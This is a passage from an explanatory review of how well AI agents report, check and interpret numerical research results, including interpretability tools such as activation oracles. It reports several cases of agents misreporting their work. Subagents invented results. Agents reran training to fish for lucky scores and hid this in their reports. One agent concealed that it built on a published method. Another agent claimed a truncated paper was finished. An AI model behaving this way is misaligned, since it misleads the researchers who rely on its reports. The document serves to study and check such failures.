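In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was a value labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. In another paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

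The checker could still miss the error in run B. The table cell has the words "B", "mean" and "accuracy" around it, and in the log, 0.886 appears with "B", "1" and "accuracy". They share two words out of four different ones, which gives a score of 2 / √(4 × 3), or about 0.58. None of the ten decoys, which run from 0.876 to 0.896, occurs in the log. The program would certify the false mean unless a long caption lowered the score below 0.12. Word matching works well for distinguishing an accuracy from a running time, but it can't verify that a number reported as a mean is actually an average.

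Of the 85 labeled numbers that the checker certified, the annotators had labeled 78 as traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the checker's thresholds before they labeled anything. In submissions they had set aside until the checker was finished, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The checker achieves this accuracy with low coverage, certifying only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. Of the uncertified numbers, 57% were traceable in the set-aside submissions after reweighting, and 72% were in the earlier sample, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would usually be wrong.

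Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 correct numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right value but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once. In six, the decoys fitted equally well, as they often do in a dense grid of similar results. In the remaining 18, another entry in the files scored higher than the true source.

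Given the same evidence as the annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognized more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the 53 unsupported ones (19, compared with the checker's seven). Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

The checker was applied to 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in those of each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are. They argue that the checker finds sources equally well for all agents, because it certified about half of the numbers labeled traceable both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the others.

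That argument is flawed because about 40% of the labeled numbers came from those the checker had certified, even in papers where it had certified very few. This makes the agents' rates look more alike than they are. The team estimates that the checker finds the sources of only about a third of traceable numbers overall, and at that rate it could not certify 76% of the numbers in any paper. It must therefore find sources more easily in the files of the two OpenAI agents, perhaps because those files have clearer labels. The agents probably differ less in accuracy than the certified shares suggest.

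### A second judge passes twice as many papers

To test whether the integrity verdicts depend on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again, with the same instructions, criteria and grading code. Claude passed 12 of them and GPT-6 Astra had passed six. They agreed on 22. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that it had passed. (The sample deliberately included many papers that had passed the first time, so 12 in 30 is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.)

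Each judge might favor agents from its own company. These are the shares of integrity criteria that submissions failed:

| Developer of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra with every group. It was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions that difference could easily be chance. Both judges ranked the groups in the same order, so favoritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to fully explain the OpenAI agents' lead.

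Nobody has checked the disagreements to see which judge was right more often. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the models may not explain all of the difference between their verdicts. The ranking of the groups is better supported than the figure of 21 passes in 135, which might have been twice as high with a different judge.

The judges also check few numbers. Only about 2.4 of GPT-6 Astra's criteria per submission concerned where numbers came from, so it examined mainly the headline results. An agent that gets those right can pass even if many numbers elsewhere in the paper are untraceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that this happened with Claude Opus 5.5, which did well with the judge although the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. That percentage could also be low because the checker had difficulty with some agents' files.

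### An agent that checks its subagents

In *Into the Unknown*, 12 of the 15 papers Claude Opus 4.8 wrote contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The model did much better on this point in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave it the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own model calls, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

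In each project, a main agent, the orchestrator, passed parts of the work to subagents. Kirgis and colleagues had told the orchestrator to double-check what the subagents reported. The researchers found five cases in the logs where a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator had caught all five, and none reached the final papers.

In one project, a repeat of the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to overturn the main finding. The agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced all the results in a paper, which makes a misplaced number much easier to find.

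Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper more attractive. If anything, the agents dropped appealing claims when the data contradicted them. In a later run on one of the two questions, GPT-5.6 Sol also honestly reported a negative result.

The five cases show that an orchestrator that compares a subagent's summary with the underlying files sometimes catches an error before it spreads. They don't establish that an instruction to double-check solves the problem. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation in two projects and did not trace every number to its source, so they could have missed small misattributions. The tasks and software also differed from those in *Into the Unknown*.

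### Reporting only the best of many runs

A number can mislead the reader even if it comes from the run that the report names. For example, if an agent trains the same model ten times and reports only the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten is on average 1.54σ above the true mean by luck alone. For a method with a true accuracy of 0.870 and a σ of 0.01, the best of ten runs would average about 0.885, and a lab might mistake the extra 0.015 for an improvement.

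*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The evaluation compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, and neither agent came close to matching it. Both then reran nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a higher score by luck.

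The transcripts show that both models recognized what the reruns would do. Claude Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). In its report, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

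Claude Fable 5 reported that its method improved performance, but it did not. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the comparison method's gain. That fell to 15% once Owen and Bye excluded the improvements they considered out of scope and accounted for its method making training slower.

To detect this practice, a reviewer has to know how many runs the agent made and which ones it left out. Checking the source of each number would not expose it, because every number has the right source. This difficulty may be one reason the judge in *Into the Unknown* rarely recorded selective reporting. The agents there may also have had less to gain from it, since about half of the problems had no single score to improve.

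Newer models left out other information. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the comparison paper in training, got the highest score with a partial copy of the published method. Its report did not name the method or mention that the model had built on existing work.

### Wrong conclusions from correct results

An agent can also report every number accurately and then draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. One of the two agents in the main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did this. Its task was to find a way for a model that makes predictions from tables to detect when new data differ from the data it learned from. The agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" and gave the agent's paper the lowest possible grade. The negative results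 may well have been accurate, but six failures are weak evidence that every other signal would fail too.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' conclusions more systematically. It gave agents the research question from each of 30 published studies of how language models behave, but not the methods or findings. The agents had to design and run the experiments and state what they found. A language model then split each agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compared them.

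In one task, an agent studies how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document is in a long prompt. The published result is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy lowest when the document is in the middle. An agent that tests only the beginning and the end will find little difference and conclude that position doesn't matter. It has reported its numbers correctly but tested too few positions. Another agent might test every position and get the full U-shape, but describe it as a steady decline because it looked mainly at the first half of the curve.

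Even the best agent had an F1 score below 50 out of 100, and results varied a lot between attempts. Wang and colleagues traced most failures to planning the research and forming the conclusion, and fewer to writing the code and running the experiments. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the scores are out of date. The automatic comparison is also imperfect, although it agreed well with human judgments in the sample Wang and colleagues checked.

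Results for the two strongest agents in *Into the Unknown* suggest that the balance has since shifted in the same direction, and that getting the numbers right may no longer be the hardest part of reporting an experiment for the best models. The judge found no numerical claims in GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers that contradicted its evidence, but none of the papers met the scientists' standard, and eight had an inadequate analysis or explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had three papers with numbers that contradicted its evidence and ten with an inadequate analysis.

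### Tasks with a score

Agents have done much better when a score defined success. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects in which agents beat human experts. In one, the agents looked for ways to train a small language model faster. In another, they improved a method for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Both projects were scored automatically, the first on training speed and the second on the trained model's performance.

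Such a task is suitable for delegation for several reasons. It comes with a test, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to measure. In *FIRE-Bench*, where agents had to design the experiments themselves, many failures began with planning. The score is also easy to read and shows after each attempt whether a change helped. Most importantly, the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of it. A lab can train a model with the proposed method and rerun the test, which is inexpensive for small models, and the new score will reveal whether the agent copied a number from the wrong run.

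Monitoring training runs, the closest of these tasks to reading a log, may also suit agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well on 79% of such checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks. A lab would still need to know what happened in the other 21% of checks, because a missed fault can waste a whole training run, while a false alarm wastes an hour.

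A score alone is not enough, however. The agents in InnovationEval raised theirs by rerunning the same training until they got a higher result by chance. A lab can guard against this by making the final measurement itself. It trains the agent's recommended method with several new seeds and reports the mean of only those runs. In the earlier example, the best of ten runs reached 0.885, but the mean of the new runs would be close to 0.870.

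## Can an assistant analyze a model's internal activations from the numbers?

Researchers who study how a neural network computes its output, a field called interpretability, work with far more numbers than a training log contains. Suppose one of them gives a text of 1,000 tokens to a language model that computes 4,096 activations for every token in each layer. An assistant might have to analyze any of these tables:

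| Data | What one number means | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The value at one position in a layer for one token | 4,096,000 per layer |
| Attention weights | How much one token attends to another | 500,500 per attention head |
| Feature statistics | How strongly a feature responds to a group of texts | A few per feature |
| Effects of changing a component | How much the output changes without the component's usual contribution | A few per component |

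Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. A feature is a pattern of activations that responds to something recognizable, such as Spanish text. Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, this is a separate neural network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list with few active entries, then reconstructs the activations from that list.

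Tables of feature statistics or component effects can be as small as an ordinary log, but raw activations are a different matter.

### Thirty-three million tokens for one layer

An activation such as −0.0312 takes eight tokens if the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits: the minus sign, the decimal point, five digits and the comma after the number. One layer's activations for the whole text then come to

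1,000 × 4,096 × 8 ≈ 33 million tokens

That is about 33 times a context window of 1 million tokens, and it covers only one of the dozens of layers in a large model. Grouping digits in threes would still leave about 25 million tokens, and rounding every activation to a whole number from 0 to 10 would leave about 8 million. With four decimals, the window would hold one layer's activations for about 30 tokens of text, or a sentence or two.

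The columns in a table of activations also have no names, and Claude did worse as ordinary tables grew to 64 columns. There is little reason to expect a model to find a pattern spread over 4,096 columns by reading the numbers.

Researchers get around this by reducing the data to short lists, letting an agent run experiments and read the results, or feeding the activations into a specially trained model without writing them out as text.

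### A network small enough to read

The numbers inside a very small network fit in a prompt. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of several image-recognition networks and asked what the networks had learned to recognize. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks. This tests activation analysis only indirectly, because weights stay fixed after training while activations change with every input.

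Claude found real structure in the numbers. Some of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Claude separated the vehicle classes from the animal classes by the signs of the weights in the last layer. Ahmed had stopped another network after three training updates, and Claude inferred that it had gone through about three.

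Claude was much worse at working out what the structure meant. It identified CIFAR-10 correctly, but it also guessed CIFAR-10 for all three networks that recognized fast food. It described a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images as one for animal photos. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Claude still found the right grouping, but it assumed the dataset's usual class order and got every pair of classes wrong. Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

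Most of these results come from single runs. The errors resemble those that models made with secretly altered plots.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had reported better results with GPT-6 Astra shortly before. Willison got the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B to interpret weights in one of their examples. Ahmed points out that their prompt for a game-playing network labeled what each input represented, so the model was not working from the numbers alone. GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

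### Words paired with activations

The best-known way to shorten the data is to look at the words that activate one neuron, which is one column of the activation table. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 received short texts with each token's activation next to it, scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a brief explanation of what the neuron responded to.

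To score the explanation, a language model used it to predict the neuron's activation for each token of a text, without seeing the real values. A program then calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used the same method with GPT-4o mini. Here is how it would work for a made-up neuron:

| | The | chef | baked | a | lasagna | and | pizza | Score |
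|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "Italian dishes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "food and cooking" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.68 |

The language model only has to handle small whole numbers next to familiar words, while the program does the statistics. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly and that they were worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them. Some low scores may come from the neurons themselves rather than from misread numbers, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short phrase describes them well.

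It is also unclear how much GPT-4 used the values, and it may have relied mainly on which words had high ones. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the original format took four times as many tokens as the text alone and was hard for a person to follow. Simpler prompts produced better explanations. *ADAG* (2026) leaves the values out of this step and puts brackets around the activating words. It uses numbers only for a neuron's effect on possible next words, scored from −10 to 10.

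Which words activate a neuron therefore seems to matter more for an explainer than how strongly they do. The evidence is indirect, because the simpler prompts were also shorter and more natural. Shuffling the values among the activating words would be a stricter test, since an explainer that uses the values should then change its explanation. The values do matter in the example above, where "food and cooking" would look like the better explanation if brackets marked all four activating words equally.

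### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can collect more data than it is given. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six tasks from published research on circuits. A circuit is the set of components in a network that together perform some task. One well-known circuit lets a small model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

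The agent was given the components of each circuit and had to find out what each one did. It could look up where an attention head attended, translate a layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, or replace a component's output with its output from a different sentence and measure how the answer changed. After each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to a description in the original paper.

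The agent agreed with the experts often enough to look competitive, but it rarely matched them completely. It did no better than a one-shot version, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and answered immediately.

Haklay and colleagues then examined whether this agreement was good evidence of a correct analysis, since the experts could be wrong themselves. One paper had described an attention head in the Pythia-160M model as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

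Claude also knew one of the answers in advance. When asked without any data, it listed the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles from memory. It never mentioned this during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed it. For another circuit, it guessed a procedure close to the published one without running an experiment. The scoring made guessing easier, because the judge had to pick one of only two to seven published descriptions for each circuit. Picking at random would be right 14% to 50% of the time, depending on the task.

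### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies of themselves:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

A model that answers only from memory should do equally well at any noise level α. Claude's accuracy on the "Mary and John" circuit barely changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude used the evidence to some extent.

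The stable accuracy at lower levels is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to one word. At α = 0.6, that word keeps about 32%, while the shuffled copy adds 48% to a random word, so the largest number is in the wrong place. Claude could still have answered correctly from memory, but it could also have done so by reading the numbers carefully. If the false peak lands on a different word in each sentence, the true peak still stands out across ten sentences.

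### Testing groups of heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

where *D*₁ is the change in the model's next-word probabilities after swapping the weights that determine where the heads look, and *D*₂ is the change after swapping those that determine what information they pass on.

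A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means a clear grouping, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group. These are the average scores:

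| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did much better than random grouping, but on most circuits they fell well short of the experts. Results also varied a lot from run to run. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts', which suggests that the test measures something real. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still be wrong about what they do.

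### Letting statistics choose the features

Haklay and colleagues told their agent which components to study. In most projects, a researcher must first find the relevant ones among thousands. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use a statistical program for this search in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each feature, the program tests whether activations are higher for one group of texts, such as Spanish ones, than for the others.

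Among 16,000 features with no relation to Spanish, about 800 would pass such a test by luck at the usual 5% significance level. The program therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires a large difference. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The remaining features responded much more strongly to texts of the right kind than to random ones. In a different network, the program also found neurons that other researchers had identified by hand.

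A second agent tries to improve each feature's description. It writes texts that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and revises the description according to seven summary scores. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original description with the versions from four rounds of revision and counted how often each came first:

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
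|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

They conclude that revision helps, because a revised description won for 83% of features with Claude and about 79% with Gemini. But there are four revised descriptions and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would win 80% of the time by chance, which is close to the results for Claude and Gemini. GPT-4o mini's original descriptions won about twice as often as chance would predict. Comparing the original with only the final version would be more informative.

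Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original description was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions recognized that it responded to informal French.

Agents with numerical tools can also analyze weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes ten tasks in which an agent has to identify what a network does, or what further training taught it, without running it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. The true scores may be higher, because runs that an automated audit flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero.

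The agents did poorly at judging whether an edit to a language model's weights could succeed at all. Some of the language models had a skill that was blocked by a fault, which an edit can repair, while others had never learned the skill. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. An agent can evidently recognize a pattern in the weights without being able to work out its consequences.

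### Feeding activations into a trained model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, usually made one by further training a copy of the model under study. A researcher can give the oracle the activations from a conversation and ask, for example, "What is the assistant's tone?"

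The activations never become text. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and software adds one activation vector (all the activations for one token in one layer) at each of them, just after the oracle's second layer:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Here **h** is the oracle's own activation vector at the placeholder, **v** is the vector from the other model, and the bars denote vector length. Writing out the activations for the 1,000-token text took 33 million tokens, but this method needs only 1,000 placeholders per layer.

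The formula rescales every vector to the same length as the oracle's own, which removes information about the vector's original length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they become identical after rescaling. The oracle's input still shows which activations are large compared with the others in the same vector, but not how large the vector is overall, so a researcher who needs that measurement still has to calculate it.

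Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting nearby words from activations. They then tested the oracles on 20 models that each gave hints about a hidden word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

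An oracle can also be right just by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations, or by drawing on its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks where the nearby text could not help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance. When they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The paper recommends asking each question again without the activations. If the oracle's answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activations.

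Scoring an activation oracle only by its yes-or-no answers can understate how well it detects a property. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that one oracle answered "No" so often in a sycophancy test that its accuracy was 50%. But when a sycophantic case and a normal one were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

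Bauer and colleagues also improved the training and found that repeated sampling filters out many wrong guesses. In their setup, single answers on the hidden-word task were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, only 19.4% of cases still had an answer, but 94.3% of those answers were right. In 1,000 cases, a user would get about 183 correct words, 11 wrong ones, and no answer for the other 806.

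### An oracle's blind spot

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on a model without the hidden behavior, then used it to examine versions that had acquired it. A lab that suspects its own model of hidden behavior may not have a version without it. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested this situation in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026).

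They used small models that were fixated on either Italian food or military submarines. One oracle came from a model with the first fixation, one from a model with the second, and one from a model with neither. Each oracle examined up to seven models per fixation, given either their raw activations or the difference between those activations and the ones from the oracle's own base model. The approximate detection rates were:

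| Oracle trained on | Italian food, differences | Italian food, raw | Submarines, differences | Submarines, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with neither fixation | 65% | 23% | 69% | 23% |
| An Italian-food model | 19% | 12% | 70% | 19% |
| A submarine model | 57% | 21% | 3% | 0% |

Each oracle largely missed its own base model's fixation but detected the other fixation about as well as the clean oracle did. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all its training examples. If every activation vector contains some trace of Italian food and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle would learn to treat it as background.

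The results for activation differences exaggerate the problem. If both models have the same fixation, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes some of the evidence that even a perfect oracle would need. Raw activations avoid this, but the clean oracle detected so little in them that the gap is small for Italian food.

The hidden-word test provides better evidence because it used only raw activations. With prompts that asked for a hint, the clean oracle recovered 38.8% of the words. Oracles trained on the word-hiding models recovered 21.6%. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes a similar experiment in which the word was still present in the activations when such an oracle failed to name it.

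Fornasiere and colleagues studied a worst case, in which the base model fully showed the behavior. An earlier version of the model that showed only a trace of the behavior might still produce a useful oracle. If the behavior emerged early in training, there may be no earlier version without it.

### From ordinary tables to activations

The trouble language models have with counting and adding numbers by reading them very likely extends to activations, because it doesn't depend on what the numbers mean. Minus signs, extra digits and unnamed columns should make it worse. An assistant needs code to average activations or correlate two neurons.

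An assistant that writes code can still choose the wrong computation, and some errors are specific to activation data. For example, attention heads often direct much of their attention to a marker at the start of the text, whatever the text is about. Haklay and colleagues' software excludes this marker and rescales the remaining weights. A program that included it would run without warning and could make dozens of unrelated heads appear to do the same thing.

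Assistants also seem to rely on familiar answers when analyzing activations, judging by Claude's guesses about image networks and its memory of a published circuit. It is less clear what an agent does when activations contradict a famous result. The noise test only weakened the evidence for the known answer, whereas Zhang and Li edited gene data to support a different one. An equivalent test for activations would swap the results of two well-known heads and check whether the agent reports the swap.

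The decline with the number of columns is the hardest result to extend to activations, because a sparse autoencoder's tables differ greatly from those in the experiments. If only 50 of 16,000 features respond to a token, a program can list those 50 with their descriptions and values, which brings the assistant's task much closer to reading a short labeled log. How well current models find patterns across many such lists remains untested.

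An activation oracle never reads the numbers as digits, so a lab can't predict its error rate from results on ordinary tables. The lab has to measure that rate separately, on activations for which it already knows the answer.

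## How can a delegated analysis be checked?

A scientist who redoes a delegated analysis by hand will probably find its errors but won't save any time. Cheaper checks exist, but each of them misses something:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan in advance | Questions or criteria changed to suit the results | A bad plan that the agent follows |
| Run the script on data with a known answer | A script that misses real effects or finds false ones | Faults that the test data don't contain |
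| Compare reported numbers with the logs automatically | Miscopied and invented numbers | The wrong calculation, copied correctly, and results left out |
| Have a model audit the agent's records | Claims that contradict the records | Errors in the records themselves |
| Check a random sample of numbers | Frequent errors | A single wrong number |
| Read the logs of the runs | Scores distorted by refusals, shortcuts or faulty tasks | Rare events in logs that nobody reads |
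| Ask a second model | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both make |

### Plans and criteria fixed in advance

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, describe a workflow that combines several of these checks. They trained a small network to imitate a scripted player of the video game Doom, then studied why it hit fewer targets when the game didn't pause for its decisions. Claude and GPT-6 agents helped design the experiments, wrote and ran the scripts, and drafted the analyses.

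Before an experiment, the researchers registered a plan with numerical criteria for each verdict. They computed a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash doesn't prove when the plan was written, so a lab should also send the hash to an outsider or publish it before the experiment starts.

Under one plan, retraining the network to make better decisions would count as a "strong success" only if poor decisions then lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Retraining reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 4.5. This was a partial success under the plan, though an agent could easily have reported it simply as a success.

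Registration can also reveal missing results. A script lists all the project's studies, including those that failed. According to this list, the researchers withdrew one study after 1,500 games because of a third-party service's terms, although they had promised to report its results whatever they were. The plan couldn't make them publish, but readers can see that the results are missing. A similar list would have exposed the agents' reruns in InnovationEval.

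### Data with a known answer

Shin and colleagues also tested every analysis script on data with a known effect (a positive control) and data without one (a negative control) before using it on the real results.

Suppose an agent writes a script to test whether longer training improves accuracy in the example log. A researcher could add 0.05 to every accuracy at step 4000 in one copy of the log and shuffle the step counts in another. The script should find an improvement in the first copy and, for most shuffles, none in the second. If it reads the loss column by mistake, it will miss the planted improvement. But if someone has labeled training accuracy as test accuracy, the script will pass both tests, because the wrong label doesn't affect the planted change. Runtime validation of table operations would also miss this error.

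Controls can also test the agent itself. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set. Even a perfect model should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher reported accuracy suggests the agent had used the test labels. In another test, they reversed the test scores of five candidate results without changing the training scores. A system that then chose a different candidate was probably selecting by test score, a practice that makes the reported result look better than it is.

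A check can't catch a mistake that it shares with the script. Shin and colleagues wrote a program to replay 150 recorded games, and it passed its first test. They had also registered a stricter check, which required the replays to match the recorded shots, hits and kills exactly in at least 90% of games. None of the 150 did. The program didn't count shots fired while a button was held down, so it put shooting accuracy at about 99% instead of between 81% and 88%. The first test missed this because it compared the program with another that treated held buttons the same way.

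### Comparing the report with the logs

In the same workflow, scripts calculate every reported number from the log files, and a program compares the numbers in the paper with those files. This method is more dependable than the claim-to-evidence checker, which infers a number's source from the surrounding words. It would catch the single-seed accuracy reported as run B's mean, because the script would calculate the true mean.

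Shin and colleagues say their checks caught two errors that agents or scripts had introduced, and neither was a miscopied number.

The first problem was in a pilot measurement of how often the network chose the same action as the scripted player. The measured agreement was 69.7%, but this included decisions made after the ammunition had run out, when firing has no effect. In later games, with those decisions excluded, agreement was 88.8%. Checking the 69.7% against the logs would not have exposed the problem, because the analysis script had apparently calculated it correctly from the wrong set of decisions.

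The second was an omission. An agent asked to typeset the paper shortened it from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished. Another agent dropped most of the citations from a draft. Checking the remaining numbers against the logs might not have caught either error, but counting words, pages and citations exposed both.

Counts are just as useful in data analysis. A researcher can compare the number of runs in the plan with the number in the report, and compare the number of rows before and after each filter. The expected number has to come from the plan, not from the agent's own list.

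### An audit of three agents' records

A model can also audit claims that a script can't check, such as a description of the method. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much such an audit depends on the records an agent leaves. They compared their own system, DiscoveryAgent, with an ordinary coding agent and Kosmos, another AI system for research.

All three agents had developed methods for classifying stars whose brightness varies. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each agent's final report and had Claude models alter 25 to make the results look better. The models changed numbers and sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed caveats and described validation that had not taken place. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims per agent. GPT-5.6 models audited the claims, so that the same model family did not both alter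 and audit them.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 out of 1 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records. It scored lower with the other two agents' records, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna fell further behind Sol on those.

DiscoveryAgent saves its state and a readable summary after each task and labels each version of its code to match. Kosmos left 50 separate packages of notebooks and other files, and the coding agent left one large, unstructured folder. One altered claim from Kosmos gave the share of stars with data in one color band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the obvious summary just pointed to another file with the true value. All three audits of the coding agent's report missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence was scattered across several experiments.

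Without any records, the auditor's F1 fell to between 0.14 and 0.32. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor flagged few claims as false. It could also answer "uncertain", which was often sensible but counted as a miss. Luo and colleagues likewise found that auditors did little better than chance with only a paper and much better with its logs and code.

Queen and colleagues designed both the test and the records that did best in it, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Half of the claims in the test were false, far more than in most reports. In a report with 5 false claims among 500, an auditor that catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones would catch nearly all 5 but also flag about 17 true ones.

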